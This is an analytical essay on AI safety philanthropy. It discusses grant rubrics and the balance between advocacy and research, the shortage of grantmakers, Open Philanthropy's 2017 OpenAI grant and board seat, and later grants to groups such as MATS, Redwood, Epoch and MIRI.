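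He thinks the field needs the opposite. He compares researchers to surveyors and advocates to carpenters. One surveyor can make a thousand carpenters more productive, but a fifth surveyor adds almost nothing when there is only one carpenter. He lists eleven policies that researchers had already proposed but nobody was turning into legislation.

The headcount is rough, but he took some care with it. He left out his own staff, everyone at Epoch AI and most researchers based in Britain, and the ratio was still nearly three to one when he allowed for the time researchers spend on advocacy. But he didn't publish the list, so readers can't check how he classified people. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a later post that agrees with him, applies the figure to the whole of AI safety in the United States, although he had excluded technical researchers.

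The ratio is probably about right for governance, but it doesn't show that the funders were biased. There may be few advocates because few good ones applied, or because charity laws make lobbying harder to fund. The surveyor comparison also holds only if the plans are sound and just need to be built. If the eleven policies wouldn't make AI much safer, more people promoting them would achieve little. The similarity between the two ratios also doesn't show that one caused the other.

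His case for advocacy in general is stronger. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, lists the campaign that stopped a moratorium on state AI laws among influential work that relied on philanthropy. A single vote in Congress can matter enormously and most attempts to sway one fail, so lobbying fits hits-based giving rather well. A hits-based funder that rejects lobbying for lack of a strong record may be stricter with advocates than its own principles suggest.

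Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, defended Open Philanthropy's staffing in the comments there. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy had more or less co-founded the Washington think tank CSET and often consulted people with policy experience. The relevant teams had only about ten people, and he thought requiring one of them to be a political veteran, on top of so many other requirements for staff, was an incredibly high bar. Green-Lowe replied that most people at think tanks write papers, and that he meant people who had run campaigns or persuaded politicians to do particular things.

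Another commenter agreed with Green-Lowe about experience but not about procedure, writing that a funder short of time can bet on instinct as long as the people betting have good instincts about the subject. That seems right, and it shows that Green-Lowe combines two separate complaints, one about the funder's lack of experience and one about its lack of written criteria. A researcher who doesn't know lobbying will still misjudge lobbyists when using a rubric, and may write a bad rubric. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, just after it rejected the centre, and under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it has since recruited Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Neither hire required it to adopt a points system.

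### Points, gaming and guesswork

Green-Lowe wants each funder to publish its criteria, give each a weight, describe what earns points and score every application. Some points should depend on things people can count. A grantmaker who still disagrees with the total should ignore it and write down why.

He thinks a large funder can easily afford this. By his estimate, Open Philanthropy was giving more than $100 million a year to AI governance, and foundations typically spend 11% to 15% on administration. A twentieth of that administrative spending would be about $600,000 a year, enough to employ a couple of people full-time to design and explain rubrics.

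One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that explicit targets would invite gaming, an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim for it. If a funder rewards meetings with Congress, lobbyists will book hundreds of pointless ones. Green-Lowe would score the quality of the meetings too, and keep adding factors until the rubric roughly matches the goal. He says restaurants know what food inspectors look for, and nobody minds, because the easiest way for a restaurant to look clean is to clean.

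A clean kitchen is most of what a food inspector wants, but even a good meeting with a congressional aide is several steps away from a safer world. Adding factors to the rubric may make it longer without bringing it much closer to that goal. People can game private judgement too. If the criteria are unclear, it helps to know the grantmakers, go to the same conferences and share their opinions, and a newcomer can't do that by reading a web page.

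Karnofsky and Green-Lowe each find the other's preferred method unpredictable for applicants. Karnofsky thought formal processes were also slow and prevented honest conversations about the chances of getting a grant. Green-Lowe had months of conversation under the informal method and still couldn't predict the outcome. Informality helps applicants only if the grantmaker tells them its doubts early enough for them to respond.

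A single measure of value would be better than several proxies, if anyone could calculate it. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, who had also worked at the centre, once suggested to Green-Lowe that funders compare projects by "micro-dooms" averted per dollar. One micro-doom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A $2 million grant that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100 micro-dooms at $20,000 each, and in principle a funder could compare that figure with any other grant's.

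The manager had since changed his mind. He told Green-Lowe in 2025 that it was very difficult to make correct estimates and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best qualitative guesses. He thought this was the standard view. If the estimate of 0.01 points could be ten times too high or too low, a micro-doom could cost anywhere from $2,000 to $200,000.

Green-Lowe replies that a rough number with honest error bars is still better than no number. If grantmakers can't get the order of magnitude right, he adds, they don't know enough to choose between grants and should fund every plausible one in the most effective category, which he believes is advocacy. The last step doesn't work, because knowing that advocacy is the most effective category requires the kind of comparison he has just supposed nobody can make.

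Estimates of this kind are more useful for comparing similar projects. Suppose two teams want to build probes that detect sabotage by AI systems. Nobody knows whether companies will use such probes or whether the probes will work on much more capable systems, but those doubts apply about equally to both teams, so they mostly cancel out. A grantmaker can judge that one team is twice as likely to produce a good probe without knowing the value of either in micro-dooms. Hardly any doubts cancel out when the comparison is between a probe and a lobbying campaign. Both these estimates and the unaided judgement that funders use instead are therefore least reliable for the choice Green-Lowe cares about most, which is between research and advocacy.

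### Too few people to write it all down

Funders also cite a lack of staff. Linchuan Zhang, a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* that everyone there was part-time, and usually very part-time, on top of a demanding main job. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, Habryka, who has also worked for the fund, estimated that it made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff, or nearly 170 per full-time equivalent. He guessed that Open Philanthropy's field-building team made 350 to 450 a year with seven or eight people, or roughly 50 each.

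Green-Lowe's remedy is to hire more people. Habryka answered on LessWrong that very few qualified people want to be full-time grantmakers, though many will do it for ten hours a week. A fund that hires someone part-time spends as much effort judging the candidate as it would for a full-time post, but gets a quarter of the hours and tends to lose the person sooner. Good salaries are hard to offer because people worry about self-dealing in charities. Green-Lowe asked whether experienced grantmakers from ordinary foundations could handle budgets, management and targets while part-time advisers supplied the technical knowledge. This is sensible, at least for large grants to organisations, where budgets and management matter more than they do for one researcher's salary.

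A shortage of staff is a good reason not to write a long letter to every rejected applicant, but a weaker reason not to publish a rubric, which only has to be written once and might deter applicants who have no chance.

At the Long-Term Future Fund, as at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, each manager who reviews an application gives it a single score from −5 to +5, and funding depends on whether the average meets a threshold. The threshold used to vary between 2.0 and 2.5 and later rose to 2.9, so an application that averaged 2.7 could have succeeded one year and failed the next.

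A single score from each manager has some advantages of a formal system. The fund can see how strongly its managers disagree, and it can raise or lower its standards by changing one number. Managers can also give a score below zero if they fear a project would do harm. But they don't award points for particular qualities, so an applicant can't predict the score or learn much from it. According to one of the managers, they hold different principles on purpose. *Our grantmaking process* lists the factors that the AI Risk Mitigation Fund considers, but doesn't give them weights. Green-Lowe calls the single score a step in the right direction, but says it only turns a subjective judgement into a number.

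Here too, a proposal that divides opinion can fail because scores are averaged. If three managers score a project and one gives it +5, the other two scores must average at least 1.85 for the project to reach 2.9. Two scores of +5 are enough if the third is −1, but not if it is −2. The fund's method therefore combines the caution of a committee with the opacity of private judgement, but it is quick and gives more protection against one manager's bad idea.

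### The May 2026 exchange

The shortage of AI safety grantmakers became a topic of public discussion in the spring of 2026. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world worked as one. Six weeks later, Muehlhauser wrote that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually left millions of dollars unspent for another year.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied on 17 May that he found this confusing. He said he could name five organisations, among them MATS and the AI testing groups METR and Apollo, that could each use another $10 million well, even by Coefficient Giving's own standards. The Survival and Flourishing Fund brings in temporary grantmakers, sometimes including Alexander, who look around for a month or two and send millions to organisations that seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving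 could do it too, and if it doesn't, the Survival and Flourishing Fund may be doing harm and should stop.

Muehlhauser answered the next day, without discussing the five by name. He said a good organisation may still be short of money because it wants donors besides Coefficient Giving, and money from other donors is scarcer. It may be able to do some good with more money, but not enough to clear the funding bar, the lowest expected return at which the funder will make a grant. Its plans may have grown since its last grant, and staff can't reassess it every few months, or it may still be in the queue. He also expected most of the new staff time on his team to go into strategy and active grantmaking. Another commenter noted that almost all of Alexander's five had already received money from Coefficient Giving, most of them within the past year.

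The funding bar resolves the dilemma for Muehlhauser, because a quick grant can be better than nothing and still worse than saving the money for something else. But in giving the last two reasons, he concedes Alexander's point that some good organisations are waiting only because nobody has time to look at them.

Whether staff should look at quick grants first depends on how far above the bar those grants are. Suppose a quick $10 million grant takes 20 hours of staff time and does 10% more good per dollar than saving the money would. The gain is worth $1 million, or $50,000 an hour. An organisation that staff design themselves might take 400 hours and do three times as much good per dollar as saving the money. On $10 million, that gains $20 million, which is also $50,000 an hour. If the quick grant were 30% better than saving the money, it would gain three times as much per hour as the new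 organisation. Aaron Scher, another commenter, wanted much more evidence that active grantmaking works before accepting that the funder needed more people for it. Without such evidence, outsiders can't make this calculation with real figures.

Someone else asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate less rigorously instead of hiring. Hazell replied in June that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already investigating less rigorously than a year earlier. More than 1,500 people had applied for the jobs, according to a rejection email one applicant posted, but Muehlhauser said that too few met the bar and that managers had little time to train people.

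### Would a rubric shut out hits?

If funders chose grants by score alone, the kind of rubric that Green-Lowe used for homelessness services would exclude hits, because it adds up points for each criterion and caps the points each can earn. The caps do little harm when the best rehousing programme houses perhaps twice as many people as an average one. But in a field where the best grant may do hundreds of times as much good as a typical one, they hide most of the difference.

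Adding up scores can favour the safe project from the earlier example, which has a 90% chance of doing 10 units of good, over the long shot, which has a 2% chance of doing 1,000. If a reviewer gives up to ten points for the chance of success and up to ten for the size of the gain, the safe project might get 9 and 5, and the long shot 0 and 10. The safe project then wins by 14 points to 10, although the long shot has more than twice the expected value. The long shot would still get 10 points if it could do 100,000 units of good.

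This is a fault in the scale, and a funder can fix it by scoring in powers of ten. A gain of 10 units scores 1 and a gain of 1,000 scores 3. A 90% chance of success subtracts 0.05 points and a 2% chance subtracts 1.7. The totals are 0.95 and 1.3, so the long shot correctly ranks higher. Adding these scores is equivalent to multiplying probability by value, so the rubric now ranks projects by expected value. The ranking is only as good as the guesses behind it, but the grantmaker was making those guesses anyway. This may also be the sort of process Karnofsky had in mind when he made his exception.

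Green-Lowe's own proposal is milder, since a grantmaker may overrule the total score. But explaining an exception takes effort, and a junior grantmaker who has to defend one to a boss may choose something that scores well instead. Karnofsky worried about the same temptation when staff wrote up grants for the public. Applicants would also read a published rubric and leave out whatever earned no points, as some scientists seem to do when they write for a review panel.

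A funder could avoid some of this by publishing the criteria but keeping the scores advisory, and by requiring no explanation for a small share of grants, like the old discretionary 10%. Zhang thought a grantmaker does the most good by finding more excellent grants and making sure they go well, rather than by sorting marginal cases more accurately. Zhang's experience suggests scoring would matter least in finding and supporting excellent grants, since a rubric mostly helps with marginal cases. It wouldn't help a funder find a mathematician who is ready to start an institute, though filling in a page of scores would hardly have delayed a 12-day approval.

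A rubric might not have changed the result for the Center for AI Policy. Green-Lowe's former colleague acknowledged that the centre had hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and lost two founding members early over disagreements about direction. Any reasonable scoring system would take points off for these problems. But with a rubric, Green-Lowe would have known which points he had lost and could have argued about them while the centre was still open.

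## The 2017 OpenAI grant and bets that can do harm

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy published its reasons for giving $30 million to OpenAI, which was then a small non-profit laboratory and now makes ChatGPT. The grant was larger than all the funder's previous AI safety grants combined. Most long shots that fail only waste money, but some critics think this one did harm by helping to speed up the technology that the funder wanted to make safe.

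### A seat on the board

The grant gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years as general support. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected extra money for OpenAI to do some good, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership.

OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy answered with a proposal for the partnership. So the theory of impact was the funder's own. It went roughly like this:

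1. Transformative AI arrives within about 20 years, and OpenAI is one of the few organisations that shape how it goes.
2. Karnofsky, who plans to visit about once a week, gets a real say in what OpenAI does.
3. He argues for more research on alignment (giving AI systems the goals their developers intend) and more study of future policy problems, and OpenAI does more of both.
4. OpenAI's standing makes safety research more respectable, and talented people elsewhere take it up.
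5. When AI becomes dangerous, OpenAI handles it more carefully than it otherwise would have.

The grant was also a hits-based bet. Open Philanthropy explained its size partly by a willingness to spend a lot "for a relatively small chance of very large impact". It thought predictions more than ten years ahead were so unreliable that a close relationship with a leading laboratory was worth more than any particular line of research. Open Philanthropy therefore had a fairly definite theory of how it would gain influence, but was deliberately vague about how it would use that influence.

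Open Philanthropy stated one reservation. OpenAI had stressed distributing AI widely when it launched, and Open Philanthropy thought this might increase the danger if some breakthroughs needed to stay secret. By 2017, Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement with OpenAI's leaders, but it expected some later. It did not discuss the possibility that its $30 million would speed up AI progress.

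It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had identified OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the best partners largely on the views of its technical advisers. The 2016 essay called for disclosure of such ties but didn't forbid them. They still weaken the case for the grant, because the advisers' opinion of OpenAI was one of the main reasons for it.

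### The price of the seat

*An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, a blog post by Ben Hoffman (April 2017), disputed that the funder had found a bargain. Donors had pledged about $1 billion to OpenAI, so the $30 million grant was only 3% of its eventual endowment. Hoffman inferred that OpenAI must be getting something other than money, which he thought was a leading AI safety funder's public endorsement. A year later, someone deciding where to work or give might see the grant and conclude that OpenAI was a safety project.

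A reader pointed out that pledged money isn't yet available to spend, so $30 million might matter a good deal to OpenAI in the short term. Hoffman replied that this would be no better, since the grant would then be enlarging and speeding up an organisation he thought was making AI more dangerous. If the money didn't matter, Open Philanthropy had traded on its reputation instead.

The money probably mattered for a while. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies a budget of roughly $32 million. Open Philanthropy's $10 million would have covered nearly a third of that. By OpenAI's count, Elon Musk, the best-known early donor, gave $38 million in total before leaving the board in 2018 (Axios, *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's lawyer told a jury that Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter and stopped during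 an argument over the organisation's future (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A reliable $10 million a year must have helped after that.

In another 2017 essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman considered two possibilities. If OpenAI's research led towards superintelligence, OpenAI would deprive DeepMind of a comfortable lead. A laboratory far ahead of its competitors can stop and check its work, but one with a close rival is tempted to skip steps. OpenAI's habit of publishing its results would also bring in more rivals. If the research didn't lead towards superintelligence, OpenAI would merely divert money, talented people and Karnofsky's time from organisations working on the real problem.

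Hoffman thought the second possibility more likely. That now looks wrong, so his warning about a race is the more important part of the essay. But the warning is mostly an argument against founding OpenAI, which others had done more than a year before the grant.

### What happened at each step

Open Philanthropy was right about the first step, that OpenAI would become important. KTVU's *Live updates* put the company's value at $852 billion when a federal court threw out Musk's lawsuit against it in May 2026. Very few people in 2017 would have bet $30 million on OpenAI becoming that important.

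We know much less about the second and third steps. Karnofsky served on the board for about four years. Moskovitz, whose money funded the grant, later wrote in comments on the EA Forum that he wasn't sure what he could share "for legal reasons", but that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to think about them. These comments describe what Karnofsky did, but not what OpenAI did differently as a result. Open Philanthropy had planned an in-depth review at the end of the three years, which would have examined that. It didn't renew the grant, and if it carried out the review, it doesn't seem to have published it.

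In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on aligning superintelligence. Anyone judging the grant that summer could have counted this pledge as a success, but OpenAI disbanded the team doing the research less than a year later.

By then the partnership had lost most of its people. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and in 2021 founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. Karnofsky, who was married to Daniela Amodei by this time, gave up his seat because of the conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had counted its staff's friendships with people at OpenAI as an advantage because they would make communication easier, but those friendships led to the loss of its seat when the friends left to start a competitor.

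Helen Toner joined the board the same year. She had worked for Open Philanthropy in its early years and was now at the think tank CSET. She didn't represent the funder, but she had similar concerns and was still on the board when the fifth step came closest to being tested.

In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Three days later, Salter (2023) noted in *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread* that 500 employees were threatening to resign unless Altman came back. He returned within the week, and Toner lost her seat. Fan and Nguyen (2025) record in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that Altman later rejoined the board.

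It isn't clear that the directors acted because of safety. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written during the crisis, quotes both the chief operating officer and the interim chief executive denying that the dismissal was about a safety disagreement. But directors can't oversee safety or anything else if they don't believe what the chief executive tells them, so the stated reason for the dismissal was closely related to why Open Philanthropy had wanted a board seat.

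The attempt failed because the directors' legal power gave them little leverage once the staff were ready to quit. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 survey in the Harvard Law Review, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic gave their boards unusually wide discretion to counter the pressure for profit. OpenAI's board used that discretion and had to reverse itself within days. Open Philanthropy's case had dealt with how to get a director onto the board, but hardly at all with whether the board could enforce an unpopular decision.

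The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 with oversight conditions, while acknowledging concerns about conflicts of interest and the board's independence. The non-profit now holds a 26% stake in the company, worth about $130 billion, and has power over safety decisions through a committee. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, the attorneys general also get regular meetings and 21 days' notice of changes that might weaken their monitoring.

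People disagree about how much control this leaves with the non-profit. According to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, Musk's lawyer argued at the trial that the non-profit was only nominally in charge and had hired its first employees a month earlier. The judge dismissed Musk's claims. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, writes that the non-profit board still controls the company, but that its new members press harder for returns to investors and another sudden firing of Altman is unlikely. Two public officials did more to secure the remaining safeguards than anything a donor arranged in 2017.

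### OpenAI without the grant

The best defence of the grant is that OpenAI would have gone ahead without it. After rereading messages from the time and talking to Karnofsky, Moskovitz put the probability that OpenAI would not have started up without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought it would most likely have run low on money sooner, and so would have raised investment and created its for-profit arm before 2019. The other founding donors might also have given more. He hoped that the grant had slowed AI progress, and doubted that it had sped it up.

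He is hardly neutral, but he is clearly right that the grant didn't create OpenAI. The fair comparison is with an OpenAI that was poorer for two or three years, or that answered to investors earlier. It is hard to say which would have been safer. A poorer laboratory runs fewer experiments and may make its discoveries later, while one that takes investors' money sooner may have more computing power and less freedom to be careful. In either case, the effect of $30 million was probably small compared with that of the billions OpenAI raised afterwards.

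Moskovitz also recalled Altman's attitude as a friendly invitation to join in, with "no worries if not". If he remembered correctly, OpenAI didn't badly need the money, and the grant can't have accelerated it much. But then Open Philanthropy may not have needed to pay $30 million for the seat, which again raises Hoffman's question about what OpenAI was getting in return. If Open Philanthropy's endorsement persuaded people who cared about safety to work at OpenAI, some of them will have ended up making its systems more capable. Nobody has a good estimate of that effect, which could easily be larger than the effect of the money.

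Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He agreed that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more concerned about risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He called OpenAI's overall effect "highly debatable" and rejected the suggestion that the grant had done net harm, since much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

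That was ten months before the board's defeat. In July 2025, discussing unusual governance structures on 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky said he was "less positive" about them than he used to be. They had once appealed to him as one of the few things in AI that seemed solid, because they are hard to undo. He had since become more concerned that they can go wrong unexpectedly and provoke a backlash. The 2017 grant relied on much the same idea, though he was not passing judgment on it. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, where his wife's stake is worth a great deal, and he told listeners not to take his views on trust.

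Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, was harsher in a comment under Salter's post. He criticised effective altruists for giving Altman money and credibility before they had good reason to trust him, and then for mostly keeping quiet about OpenAI's faults. Funding a company can discourage criticism, because a funder who hopes to persuade its leaders in private has a reason not to criticise them in public, and may stay quiet for as long as that hope lasts.

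My reading of all this can't be very precise, but the grant seems to have bought real access and little lasting change.

The harm the grant did is harder to estimate. It was probably modest if only the money mattered, but could be considerable if the endorsement attracted many of OpenAI's early researchers.

### When failure costs more than the stake

When a company fails, its venture investors lose only the money they invested. The company may also have hurt other people, and those losses don't appear in the investors' accounts, but a philanthropist trying to improve the world has to count them. This difference weakens the comparison between philanthropy and venture investing more than any difference in how philanthropists and investors pick projects.

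Suppose a grant has a 5% chance of doing 1,000 units of good and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 50 units. If it also has a 4% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm, its expected value falls to 10, which may still look worthwhile. But if the true chance of harm is 6%, its expected value is −10. An error of two percentage points, far too small for anyone to notice in advance, is enough to make a good grant a bad one. If the grant could do no harm and its chance of success were two points lower than estimated, its expected value would still be 30 units.

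Making more grants doesn't help this funder either. A hundred grants, each with a 5% chance of a hit and a 6% chance of a disaster, will produce five hits and six disasters on average. If failures were harmless, a large portfolio would probably include a hit that made up for them, but here it makes a loss more certain.

Karnofsky now thinks that the odds of doing good rather than harm in AI are very close to even. In the 2025 interview, Rob Wiblin asked whether a well-chosen project could be 60% likely to help, or whether it was more like 51/49. Karnofsky thought it was worse than 51/49 if one counts effects on the whole long-run future, and said he had to live with the possibility that his own impact would prove negative. He gave the example of alignment research, which might succeed and give people false confidence, or might draw effort away from a better approach. If the good and bad outcomes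 are equally large, odds of 60/40 are worth 20% of the full benefit and odds of 51/49 only 2%, so a funder who assumes 60/40 when the odds are really 51/49 overrates the project tenfold. Karnofsky accepted that 60/40 is more reasonable for someone with a narrower aim, such as a good result over the next few decades.

Possible harm also changes how a funder should treat other people's doubts. If ten funders each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The 2016 essay advised funders not to wait for consensus, which is good advice when the worst result is a wasted grant. But when a project could do damage, rejections by nine other funders are a reason to look again. OpenAI doesn't fit this pattern, since it had plenty of willing donors.

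### Whether a better test would have caught it

Karnofsky's test of picturing the worst plausible case would have revealed much of the danger, because people had already described it in print. Open Philanthropy listed Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) among the sources it published with the grant. Alexander argued that OpenAI's plan to share AI widely made most sense if progress was slow and control was easy. If AI instead jumped from below human ability to far above it, sharing would favour whoever was most careless.

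But finding the danger would not necessarily have stopped the grant, because the more dangerous OpenAI might become, the more useful it would be to have a sensible director there. The same worst case can be a reason to avoid an organisation or to get close to it, and the test doesn't determine which. Karnofsky said on the podcast that before a big decision Open Philanthropy tries hard to understand the downsides, and generally goes ahead if the upsides still seem larger. It could have followed that procedure faithfully in 2017 and still made the grant.

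A more detailed theory of impact would have helped more, at least with the steps that failed. A sceptical colleague could have asked what would happen to the board seat if Karnofsky had to leave, which was plausible because he was engaged to an OpenAI researcher's sister. They could also have asked what a few directors could do if the chief executive and staff opposed them, or if OpenAI stopped being an ordinary non-profit. In 2017 its founders were already considering a for-profit subsidiary whose 12-member board would include four Musk appointees, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. It isn't clear whether Open Philanthropy knew of those talks.

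Good answers might have led to better terms. Open Philanthropy could have asked for the right to name Karnofsky's successor, or said publicly what would make him resign. It could also have accepted OpenAI's original request and paid only for safety research, although OpenAI might then have moved its own money to other work.

However, none of those questions is about speeding AI up. A theory of impact sets out the steps to a good result, and the harm would have come through different steps. The money pays for more researchers and computing, the lab produces a striking result, investors and rivals rush in, and everyone has less time to work on safety. This could happen even if Karnofsky was an excellent director and every step of the original theory went to plan. To catch it, somebody has to write out the steps to harm as carefully as the steps to success, and estimate how likely each outcome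 is.

In its 2024 call for governance proposals, Open Philanthropy asked applicants to do something like this by identifying the harms that mattered most. The 2017 grant had no such applicant because Open Philanthropy had designed the partnership itself, and the people best placed to describe how it could cause harm were the ones proposing it.

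## How critics and defenders judge the AI safety portfolio

A hits-based funder asks people to judge its whole portfolio, so even if the OpenAI grant did harm, that alone wouldn't show that the portfolio failed. Defenders of the AI safety grants point to a few small early grants to groups that became some of the field's main organisations. Critics reply that the funder has become too cautious, and that its main donors' preferences have kept it from funding some of the best long shots.

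### The successes

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) has the fullest list of successes. The essay is an appeal to donors who could give at least $250,000 a year, and it doesn't discuss any failed grants.

MATS, the training programme that got $250,000 in 2019, is the defenders' usual example. Its first full cohort ran without any permanent full-time staff, but it now employs a few dozen people and accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants. According to Berger's annual letter for Coefficient Giving, its alumni account for a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. (He also discloses that his wife has worked there since December 2025.)

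The essay also cites Redwood Research, whose work on AI control has spread to the UK government's AI Security Institute. The British government and the 2025 International AI Safety Report have cited data from Epoch AI, which started in 2022. Percy Liang at Stanford used the funder's money to create Cybench, a set of hacking tasks that testers now routinely run on new models before release.

In 2026 Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended renewals of about $70 million each for Redwood and Epoch, and Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. The renewals show how highly Coefficient Giving rates these groups, but they are weak evidence that it was right, because it both made the early bets and judged the results. It lists both groups among the cases where its grantmakers encouraged grantees to propose something bigger, so some of the growth was its own idea. The British institute's interest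 in AI control is stronger evidence, because the institute had no grant decision to justify.

The grant to MATS probably made a difference, because very few other donors would have paid for it in 2019. But interest in AI safety grew so fast after ChatGPT appeared in 2022 that somebody else would probably have started a similar programme. If so, the grant gave the field a head start of perhaps three or four years. The share of alumni who work in the field, more than 80%, also overstates the programme's effect, because MATS rejects more than nine applicants in ten and presumably keeps the most committed. If, for example, 80 out of 100 alumni work in AI safety and 55 of them would have done so anyway, MATS has added 25 people to the field, plus whatever it did to make the other 55 better at their jobs.

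It is easier to argue that Epoch's work depended on donors, because companies often have little commercial reason to publish careful data on AI trends. Without that work, the public might have had to rely on the companies' own statements. It is harder to say how soon somebody else would have thought of AI control if Redwood hadn't. Redwood was working on it before most companies had AI agents writing their code, which is when the idea may start to look obvious.

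One former grantmaker has written that many of the funder's most impressive successes are too sensitive to publish. That may well be true, but it leaves outsiders with only the examples the funder chose to publish.

### Too much that is easy to check

Some AI safety researchers think the funder favours experiments on current AI models because the results come quickly and a grantmaker can check them. They want more money for theory, meaning mathematical and philosophical work on how a far more capable system would behave.

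The critics also argue that the grants could do more harm than good, even if every funded experiment succeeds. They think the funder is counting on AI systems of roughly human ability to work out how to align much more powerful ones. In their view, people can't safely hand over that job without the theory needed to know what to ask for, and the funder has neglected theory. They add that the experimental work speeds up AI development by making today's systems easier to direct and therefore more useful.

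The critics also think the funder's size makes the neglect of theory worse. Other donors see how much it spends on technical research and assume that somebody is already funding theory. Researchers who would rather work on theory take experimental jobs that they privately think won't matter, because those are the jobs available.

The claim that the grants do net harm holds only if theory is both necessary and achievable in time, and the experimental work speeds up AI enough to outweigh its benefits. Research that makes models follow instructions better may speed up AI that much. Activation monitoring is much less likely to, since a probe that detects sabotage doesn't make a model more capable, though it might make a company more willing to deploy the model.

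The milder claim, that theory deserves more money, depends on what the field lacks. According to Berger's letter, the funder thought in early 2025 that better AI was making experimental safety work more tractable, and concluded that the field was now mainly short of funding and talent rather than useful research paradigms. The critics think the field still lacks a good paradigm. The funder's preference for experiments is a sensible response to new opportunities if its view is correct, but if the critics are right, it is paying more and more people to work on the wrong problem.

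The funder can fairly claim to support people who disagree with it. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, write that in the early years it backed many grantees who disagreed about both the dangers of AI and the remedies, which they regard as a strength. It later ran an essay contest and gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged its thinking. It also funded the groups behind two papers with opposing findings on whether AI models help people make biological weapons. But both papers tested current models, so a funder could support both groups and still neglect theory.

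### The grants to MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a good test of how the funder has treated theory. MIRI was founded in 2000 and turned to full-time technical research in 2013, mainly on a programme called Agent Foundations. One problem the programme studied was how a reasoning system should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that are too hard for it to check. An answer might help people predict how a very capable system would reason, but the steps from there to preventing a catastrophe are many and hard to describe.

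In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers. It first did an unusually thorough review of five recent results that MIRI had picked as particularly noteworthy. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics wrote reviews, and a programme officer spent about 100 hours on the research agenda. Staff and advisers then met for a full day.

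Open Philanthropy judged the combined output poor, comparing it to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. One paper impressed its outside reviewer, but the advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's systems. MIRI (2016) accepted that the outside reviews were "generally negative".

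Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway. Its staff weren't confident in their own assessment, because few people were qualified to judge the work and the adviser who had thought about these problems longest was also the most optimistic. They valued having some researchers look for ways standard approaches could go wrong, and they wanted to recognise MIRI's early writing on how to give AI systems the right goals. They felt they could have justified any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one that best signalled their attitude.

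| Year | General support for MIRI | Basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Staff judgement after a mostly negative review |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | Staff judgement after one very positive review |
| 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | Combined judgements of a committee |
| 2020 | $7.7 million over two years | Combined judgements of the same committee |

Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI in 2017 mostly because of a single review. The reviewer, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety, was very positive about "logical induction", MIRI's newest result on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) reports that the organisation was still sceptical, on balance, after considering its advisers'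 opinions, but was now more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

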